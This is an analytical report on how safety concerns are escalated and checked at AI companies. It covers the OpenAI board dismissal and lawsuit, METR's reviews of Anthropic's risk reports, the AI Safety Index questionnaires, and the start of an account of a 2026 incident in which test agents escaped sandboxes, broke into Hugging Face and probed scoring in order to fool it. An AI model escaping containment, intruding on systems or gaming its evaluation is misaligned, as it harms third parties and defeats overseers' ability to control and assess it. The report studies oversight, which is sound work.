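"Not mentioned" describes only what OpenAI published. WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever and may have examined all three episodes in detail. It may have found good evidence that Altman was right about the DSB, in which case the short summary was unfair to him.

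### How the concerns reached the directors

Sutskever also testified in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the dismissal, but thought it infeasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". As a director, he needed no reporting channel to reach the rest of the board. He delayed escalation because of how he expected them to respond, which an assessor would not learn from an organization chart.

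When he did act, he bypassed Altman. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". One or more of the independent directors had asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them the memo, which warned about Altman's honesty, as a disappearing email meant to leave no copy in their inboxes, because he feared a leak. The memo survived as a court exhibit, but an auditor who searched only the company's ordinary mail might never have found it.

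The directors then had a long list of allegations, many of them secondhand, and the names of people who could confirm or refute them. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had spoken to the people he suggested, and he recalled no discussion of doing so. His account fits WilmerHale's finding that the board acted without a full inquiry. A director who spent an afternoon talking to Kwon and reading the DSB's approval records could have given the board much better evidence about GPT-4 Turbo than the jury heard from Sutskever two and a half years later.

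### Why the two methods produced different evidence

WilmerHale's client was the committee, which could decide how much to publish. Privilege, the rule that protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, gave the committee a legal basis for withholding the rest. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that directors may ask more candid questions when they don't expect the answers to be published, but it left outsiders unable to trace the conclusions to any evidence. In the lawsuit, by contrast, the parties submitted hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, as Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*.

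Privilege also limited testimony in the lawsuit. It covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so Sutskever had to testify about what he had seen and written. But his lawyer told him not to reveal what his lawyers had told him about who else had a copy of a second memo, in which he had criticized Brockman.

When a witness or company refused to provide evidence, the court could order them to do so. Later that month, a magistrate judge ordered Sutskever to hand over the Brockman memo and sit for another deposition about his financial stake in OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says*, 2025). An earlier order made OpenAI produce planning documents about its restructuring (Koenig, *OpenAI Can't Keep For-Profit Shift Docs From Musk*, 2025). WilmerHale had no such power and depended on the cooperation of former directors, who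 could have refused, and of employees, who had reason to be careful.

Cross-examination helped readers judge the witnesses. Eddy's questions showed that parts of Sutskever's memo were hearsay. In one part, Sutskever reported what Murati had told him about her conversation with another executive. Musk's lawyers established that Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. WilmerHale's lawyers may have asked equally good questions, but OpenAI did not publish their questions or the answers.

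Still, nobody in the lawsuit was trying to give a balanced account of safety reviews at OpenAI. Musk's lawyers looked for evidence that the company had abandoned its charitable mission, and OpenAI's lawyers looked for reasons to reject that claim. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* noted that Musk stood to gain if the case hindered a competitor. Neither side needed to list every release that should have gone through the DSB and check what happened to each. Critics and litigants picked the three known episodes because they looked suspicious, so these episodes don't show how often reviews failed. The public record would look much the same if OpenAI had made thirty releases that needed approval and the other twenty-seven had gone through properly.

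The lawsuit was also too slow to help an assessor correct a failing safety process. WilmerHale finished its review in three months, while the jury saw Murati's testimony about two and a half years after the dismissal. By then Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had all left OpenAI, which may have made it easier for them to speak, but Sutskever could no longer remember many details.

An invited review could combine some advantages of both methods if the company promised in advance to publish a written report, gave the reviewer the DSB's complete approval records, and let staff speak without management learning their names. How to protect such staff became an issue again in 2026, with three dismissals at OpenAI. The reviewer still couldn't compel testimony as a court can, but the company's dated records would probably be enough to establish which models the DSB approved and when.

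### What the court decided

On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had argued he could not claim for any harm before August 2021. The jury found that he had known of the conduct he complained about as early as 2021, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its findings.

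The court therefore made no finding on whether Altman misled Murati or the board, or whether any model skipped the DSB. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case, explains that under the verdict form, jurors who found a claim out of time did not go on to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Even if they had decided that question, they might have left the DSB episodes unresolved, since they could have based their decision on the company's restructuring alone. OpenAI's lawyers called the verdict proof that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". His complaint is fair in one respect, because the verdict did not clear anyone of the allegations about safety reviews, though it did not confirm them either.

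Musk asked the court for a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal immediately. According to Mondaq, whose coverage runs to a filing of August 10, 2026, the court had not yet granted one, and the remaining claims mostly concerned competition. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reported that, days after the verdict, a New York judge ordered OpenAI to give depositions by Altman, Brockman and others from Musk's case to the plaintiffs in separate copyright suits. Those plaintiffs want to know how commercial OpenAI's use of their work was, and have no particular reason to ask about the Deployment Safety Board.

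## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

OpenAI published so little about the WilmerHale review that outsiders had almost nothing to check. Anthropic's risk reports give them more, and since 2025 Anthropic has let an outside organization, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), compare parts of the reports with unpublished evidence. This is mostly what auditors call vouching, because METR starts from Anthropic's written claims.

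METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to carry out long tasks without human help. It is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. The tokens are valuable to METR because it also uses them for its own research and engineering, but it probably depends more on the access. Anthropic invited METR in, and might not invite back a reviewer whose findings embarrass the company. There is no sign that this softened METR's findings, some of which must have been unwelcome to Anthropic.

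Besides METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR published these six assessments of Anthropic:

| Published | Subject | What METR saw beyond the public report |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Anthropic's models | Unredacted drafts; further evidence in writing and in conversation |
| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages missing from the public version; a draft internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions |
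| May 2026 | Section on automated research, February 2026 risk report | An internal review; the questions in a staff survey; some monitoring results; the material from March |
| October 2026 | Section on misalignment, August 2026 risk report | The internal version of the report |
| November 2026 | Study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data and surveys; about 15 staff interviews |
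| November 2026 | Section on automated research, August 2026 risk report | The private version of the report; the data from the study |

### Reviews that changed the reports

Anthropic wrote the pilot report as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) read the drafts, asked for more evidence on particular arguments and commented briefly on Anthropic's redactions. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result.

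Those revisions probably made the report more accurate, but they also made it harder to use as evidence about communication inside Anthropic. The first draft shows what the company would have relied on if no outsider had asked questions. A reader of the final version cannot tell which errors staff caught and which METR caught.

For the Opus 4.6 report, METR kept more of this history by publishing separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions. The report covered eight ways a model might sabotage its work, such as deliberately doing poor safety research or hiding backdoors in code. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rated the evidence in the February version as generally clear, though more analysis would have improved it in places. In the March version, METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already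 been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was not yet available to the people who approved the release.

### A conclusion that rested on sixteen employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model able to do researchers' jobs could speed up dangerous work, including work on more powerful AI. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Its models already scored near the maximum on most of its tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer rule out many capabilities. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

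The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen respondents had put the chance at 40%, which is not a very low risk, they would have picked that option, and Anthropic could have reported the same reassuring result. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting respondents write in any percentage.

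The wording also encouraged low answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, one of its AI safety levels. The label above the main question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording and the sample size minor problems. Even if Anthropic had picked the sixteen respondents at random and they had all agreed from the start, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed, by the same calculation as for a clean sample of 16 findings.

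Five of the sixteen participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged these five directly and then wrote in the risk report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The company explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But it told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, though Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It would have been correct to write that, after the follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered.

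Anthropic asked only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk what they had meant. Such follow-up is reasonable, because people do misread survey questions, but doing it selectively can bias the result. If two people misread the question in the alarming direction and two in the reassuring direction, correcting only the first two makes the result look safer than the staff's real opinion, even though both corrections are justified. METR also pointed out that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. To check, an assessor would have to read the messages and speak to the five privately.

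METR graded the follow-up as a minor issue because it was judging an argument about a model, but for a study of escalation, the follow-up is the most useful part of the review. Five employees initially gave answers that could have been a warning, but none of these answers remained in the result published in the risk report. Anthropic had disclosed all five in the model's system card, the technical document it publishes with a release, so this wasn't concealment. But a director who read only the risk report would not have learned that nearly a third of the respondents had first answered differently.

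The published sentence also left out the word "modest". The staff had judged what Opus 4.6 could do with modest improvements, so the report slightly overstated what they had ruled out. METR's larger objection to the argument was that a model could be dangerous without fully replacing researchers. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously.

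METR agreed with Anthropic's claim but concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the months in which the public had used the model without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. It said it would likely have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A reader who skims METR's grades could miss how close it came to disagreeing. METR graded no problem "critical", its worst grade, which it reserved for problems that changed its view of the conclusion. Without the outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and would have graded some problems critical if the answers had not been good enough.

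The outside evidence gives good reason to believe that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but most of it didn't exist when Anthropic released the model in February. Leadership may have had better evidence then than the report suggests. Anthropic also sent METR an analysis of how staff used the model, its scores on a capability index and examples of its mistakes, and METR found that these added meaningful evidence of low risk. METR did not report whether the executives had this material in February, but if they did, they had a stronger basis for their decision than the survey.

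Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it redacted nothing. People would have noticed a veto, because Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. On April 27, METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review. The second left out the complaints about the missing answer and the word "modest", because METR expected Anthropic to correct both. METR published both versions and recommended the first to readers, so Anthropic's mistakes stayed on record after the company had agreed to fix them.

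### What an internal review can reveal about dissent

Anthropic also asks its own employees to criticize its risk reports. It published the internal review of the pilot report, by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, alongside METR's review. METR read a draft of the internal review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and later an internal review of the February risk report. METR did not describe what the reviewers wrote in either one, so its accounts show that Anthropic had people check its arguments, but not whether any of them dissented.

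An assessor could learn a good deal from the internal reviews. If the internal review of the February report raised the problem with the 50% option and Anthropic published the conclusion anyway, someone overruled the reviewer, and the assessor could ask who and why. If the review didn't raise the problem, the internal check missed a flaw that an outside team found within weeks. The assessor could also compare an early draft of an internal review with the final version. If a criticism disappears between the two, Anthropic may have fixed the report or the reviewer may have given in, and the report's drafts would usually show which. The dates also matter, because a review finished after a release can't have influenced it.

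Anthropic has since also had Claude review the company's assessment of misalignment risk, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August. A model can spot a weak argument, but an employee can also say what colleagues thought of it and whether anyone discouraged them from objecting.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted METR's own first review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto and again redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing its comments. Because they had no evidence beyond the report, they could judge whether its argument was coherent but not whether Anthropic had described its test results correctly. They had agreed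 to the work before Anthropic announced its plans for embedded evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR had much better access between August 12 and October 29, 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because the faster new models arrive, the less time there is to test each one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study.

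*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys of how much each team thought AI sped up its work. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. The parties agreed on a wide scope for the interviews in advance but excluded especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

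Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR, collecting data, doing analysis and commenting on the results. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring the acceleration, and it depended on them to learn what information existed and what to ask for. Its view of what might hold back further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it would have reported something different if it had stopped after the first batch of data. Because its view had changed so often, METR was not confident in its final view either.

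METR's main conclusion was that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR stressed that the estimate was uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate was a judgment based on all the evidence, and the METR staff on the project did not entirely agree on it.

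One of the main supports for it was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The interval allows for noise in the data but not for every choice METR made in analyzing them. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, it got 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement.

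Outsiders could not have made the same estimate, because they don't have scores for unreleased models. According to thezvi, adding the latest internal models raised the figure from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it.

Part of the evidence for AI's role again came from staff. In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, using a weaker model, they had reported half that gain. METR called such answers challenging to interpret. In a separate survey published in May, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported the smallest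 gains of any group. It suspected that they had in mind earlier research in which people's estimates of how much AI helped them did not match their measured output.

Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals can coexist with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made about 55% of the work that progress depends on twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, perhaps because it consists of waiting for experiments to run, the overall pace would double. So the gap between the two figures doesn't prove that the staff exaggerated, but it does mean that a company shouldn't measure its progress by their answers. In February a survey helped Anthropic argue that risk was low, and by the autumn staff reports pointed the other way. The respondents had to guess in both cases, so an assessor who distrusts the first survey should be cautious about the later polls too.

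### The public and the private risk report

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Whether the company describes its acceleration as just under twofold or about twofold therefore matters a great deal.

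In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

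In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR concluded, as quoted by NDTV, that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

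In Anthropic's defense, the public sentence matched its best guess. A company that thinks the true figure is probably a little under two can honestly write "not yet". But the public version left out the uncertainty, which in either figure is far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2. A reader of the private report would have known that Anthropic might already have passed the threshold. This kind of softening is usually hard to prove, and METR could not have identified it from the public report alone. It could do so because it had both texts and the figures behind them.

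The comparison also shows that whoever wrote the private report knew of the doubt and put it in writing, so the omission wasn't caused by an evaluator failing to pass it on. The information was lost somewhere between the private report and the public text. METR's findings don't establish who chose the public wording or whether that person thought the private caveat unimportant, too sensitive, or likely to cause alarm. Reviewing drafts with tracked changes would probably settle these questions quickly.

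### Anthropic's reply and the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day METR published the study. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that AI was speeding up the company's research, and that it was hard to say by exactly how much. He promised that in the coming weeks a report would give Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

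METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence most informative for those conclusions. The published version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

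McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that explaining what drove the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about.

The second argument is serious. If METR is right about the acceleration, a detailed account of its causes would be useful to every competitor. But the two grounds apply to much the same passages, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular redaction. Anthropic benefits commercially from secrecy, and it also judged how much secrecy safety required. Someone who doesn't compete with Anthropic could read the full hundred pages under a duty of confidence and say whether the redactions went too far. Thezvi, repeating a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wanted Congress to subpoena the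 company.

According to Rodriguez, METR admitted that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. The redactions are less of a problem for the comparison of the two risk reports, since readers know roughly what each version said about the factor of two and can decide for themselves whether the difference matters. But readers can't assess the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because most of the reasoning is missing.

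### Who had the figures, and when

METR's reviews are a good test of whether a company's written claims match its evidence. In May, METR found a miscounted answer in a one-sentence summary of a survey, and in November it found that a public estimate was stated with more confidence than the private one. Neither error would have been visible from outside the company. But each review assessed a risk or a rate of progress, and METR did not set out to follow a finding through to a decision.

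NDTV reports that McCandlish is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the official who should receive findings about the policy's thresholds. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions on November 5 and said the company had started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote on September 12 that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. So both men took the general danger seriously before METR published, but neither statement shows whether they had seen the estimate of just under two before they had to decide how the company should respond.

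With little extra work, an assessor with METR's access could have found out when one model's scores reached Anthropic's decision-makers. Anthropic finished training one of its unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, in July, and the August risk report covered it. The assessor could have taken the date of that model's first index score and asked when McCandlish and the directors each received it, and what the company decided about using the model internally between those dates. The two Anthropic researchers who helped METR would probably have known whom they sent the scores to.

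## Questionnaires sent to several companies: the AI Safety Index and the Frontier Risk Report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports covered one company, but assessors can also put the same questions to several developers and compare their answers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sent nine companies a questionnaire for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and published the replies. METR collected confidential information from four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026). Neither organization was mainly studying how developers communicate warnings internally, and neither published much about it.

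### Who answered the institute's questionnaire

The index has appeared four times since late 2024, most recently in July 2026. For that edition, institute staff collected company documents, research papers and press reports, and emailed the questionnaire on April 20. On June 3 they gave the evidence to seven outside experts, who graded the companies from A to F in six areas. The experts decided for themselves how much each of the 37 indicators should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

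Governance is the subject area most closely related to escalation. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of the policy is public, how good the policy is, and whether employees seem to feel safe using it. The fourth concerns the company's legal structure. Of the survey's 34 questions, 16 were also about whistleblowing.

| Company | Answered the survey | Whistleblowing questions | Governance grade | Overall score (A = 4.0) |
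|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Answered | B | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Answered | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | "No changes since last year" | C- | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Answered | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | "No changes since last year" | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | None | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | None | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | None | F | 0.33 |

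Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions by reporting no changes, so only three of the nine companies gave new answers to them.

Every company that answered the survey has a higher overall score than every company that didn't, though Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. But answering also gave the experts favorable evidence they would otherwise have lacked, and one of the 37 indicators was whether the company had answered. The scores therefore can't establish that the companies that didn't answer handle warnings worse. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

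Five of eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition, in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and the number of replies has not grown since. xAI answered both 2025 surveys but not this one. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times". Mistral objected that the index's framework didn't suit its way of developing models, which users can download and modify. That objection may be fair for some tests of safeguards, but any developer can answer a question about who receives an employee's warning.

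### What the answers reveal about reporting lines

Meta gave the most specific answer. It said it "is developing further protocols" for staff to report breaches of its safety framework, or a substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. All such reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An assessor could later check whether the reports reached them. However, the procedure was unfinished, and Meta mentioned no exception for reports about the Chief AI Officer's decisions.

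Anthropic replied that in February 2026 it had updated its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible breaches. This may bring out more concerns, because some people who would never file a complaint will ask a question. But the institute did not ask whether anyone records the informal inquiries, and an assessor can't trace them without a record.

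Some answers were too similar to be informative. All three companies chose the strongest option on the form, which said that the people who handle whistleblowing reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Even if a written procedure is sound, employees may not understand it, as happened at Boeing.

Only one company gave an answer about deadlines in the published replies. It promised to acknowledge a report within 7 days and provide updates within 30, but did not choose an option with a deadline for the final outcome. According to the Future of Life Institute, even the leading companies scored at or near zero on how they handle reports after receiving them, including standards for investigating them.

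None of the 16 questions covered how many reports staff had made, how many had reached the board, or whether any had changed a decision. The index therefore describes the process a warning is supposed to go through at a few companies, but not whether any warning completed it.

The institute also asked whether outside safety tests came before or after a company's own staff had broad access to a model. OpenAI chose the answer "External safety tests were completed after broad internal deployment." So at least some of the outside testers' findings came too late to inform the decision to give staff access. This is useful evidence about timing, and OpenAI had little to gain from disclosing it.

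OpenAI also described a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use and "alerts us" to actions that may break the company's security rules. It did not say who receives the alerts. If an alert goes to an on-call engineer, the engineer could stop the agent without the Safety Advisory Group ever learning of it.

### What companies put in the boxes

A company's answers can depend heavily on how it reads the questions, as Google DeepMind's replies show. One survey question was whether the latest flagship model was the same version that the company had tested. Google DeepMind answered that it had modified the model after testing but had described all the changes in its documentation. In a comment, it added that the changes were very minor and did not appear in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the public summary of that model's testing. It justified its answer by treating the earlier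 Gemini 3.0 Pro as its last "new" flagship, but it had answered the questions about outside testing for 3.1 Pro.

Google DeepMind also said its safety framework was fully implemented, as required by "the policy and the risks we have detected". If a dangerous test result was logged but never reached the people choosing safeguards, they would not know they needed a stronger one, and the company could still give this answer in good faith. Other companies described their frameworks as substantially implemented or still in progress, but they may simply have applied a stricter standard.

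Companies also report policies and plans when asked about their practices. When the Future of Life Institute asked in summer 2025 whether companies had commissioned independent tests before release, one answered yes, but explained that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with organizations it preferred not to name.

The institute did not publish who had drafted the answers. It gave each company a link that colleagues could share and warned that it would publish the responses in full, which gave companies a good reason to involve lawyers and policy staff. One company's answer to a question about which kinds of retaliation its policy prohibited included the phrase "Notwithstanding the way this question is worded". The answer may well describe the policy accurately, but a lawyer could write it without knowing whether any evaluator has ever used the reporting channel or would feel safe doing so.

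Nobody surveyed the staff separately, so the questionnaires give only the companies' official positions. The Boeing panel found a gap between executives and employees because it asked both. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Press reports provide a partial check. The experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality but marked the company down for suppressing dissent, partly because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

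### How METR gathered information from four companies

METR studied risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and to their unedited written reasoning. The companies also provided unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing.

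METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which pieces of their unpublished information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report covering all four. It sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, then made minor changes in response to their comments. METR did not need their approval for the public text. It had needed companies' approval to publish certain reports under earlier arrangements, so the new terms gave it more independence.

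But any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its unpublished information. Companies received their private reports before giving that approval, so one could have read an unflattering report and withdrawn. Readers can't tell whether the exercise began with four companies or five. The Future of Life Institute's survey is better in this respect because the institute names every company that didn't answer.

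The companies could also redact or anonymize their unpublished information. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. This rule is reasonable for a report on the risks from AI agents, but it could hide evidence about escalation. For example, if METR had learned that nobody read an alert for three weeks but decided that the delay did not affect its risk estimate, the company could have removed the incident without readers knowing.

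METR asked the four companies how they monitored AI, so it may have learned who receives monitoring alerts. The executive summary of its Frontier Risk Report covers what the agents could do and how well security and monitoring could contain them, but it contains no findings on how the companies record incidents or whether warnings reach leadership.

### The effect of working relationships on METR's wording

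METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies and that this had affected the exercise. It gave the silent exit as an example, and said it had set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

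Any careful assessor leaves out claims it can't defend. This is a problem for anyone interested in escalation, because lost warnings are hard to prove. The evidence is often a missing record or one employee's memory. A claim that a warning was lost might also seem irrelevant in a report about AI agents, in which case both of METR's reasons for omitting it would apply. METR stood by its conclusions but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public.

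### The case for asking everyone

Despite these weaknesses, a questionnaire can cover companies that would never admit an outside assessor. This matters because warnings may get lost most often at developers that don't invite assessors in. Questionnaires can also be faster. The institute took about six weeks to go from emailing its survey to distributing the evidence for nine companies, while METR's study of Anthropic alone took eleven weeks.

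The institute could also use public documents to assess the companies that ignored its survey. It concluded that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about deployment. It said it was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt deployment independently of executives. These findings are useful for judging how controls are designed, but they don't show how the controls work in practice. The institute also advised OpenAI to stop leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, but this change would not make safety findings more likely to reach the group.

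The institute can improve its questions each time it repeats the survey. In 2026, as in 2025, it asked companies to name outside testers with no financial or governance ties to them, but it added a question about each tester's ties. OpenAI named Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular in answer to the first question, then left all three off its list of testers with no financial ties. The institute could ask equally specific questions about escalation, such as how many internal safety reports a company received in the past year, how many reached the board, and how long the slowest one took.

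The Future of Life Institute hopes that comparing companies publicly will put reputational pressure on them to improve. In the latest edition of its AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though there is no evidence that the index caused either change. METR avoided comparing companies, so it put less of this pressure on them, but it obtained information that they would not have put in a public survey.

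Later assessors can also test published answers. Once Meta's new procedure is running, an assessor with access to the company could ask for the last ten reports and check when the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk received each one.

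## The Hugging Face incident: an investigation from logs

A few companies described in their AI Safety Index answers how warnings should be communicated, and records from an accident at OpenAI in July 2026 show how several real warnings were. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran the tests in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with some safeguards switched off. Agents running two of the models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on its production servers and copied private code.

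Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. One was OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructed what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response to the incident from the investigation, so most of what the public knows about that response comes from OpenAI.

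### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no fee, but they used about $400,000 in free OpenAI computing credits for the analysis. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, although their private report had contained more than 100. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

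OpenAI wrote that the agents had tried to steal the solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the automated scoring worked, so that they could fool it. The right to redact, at least, did not stop the investigators from publishing an explanation that differed from the company's.

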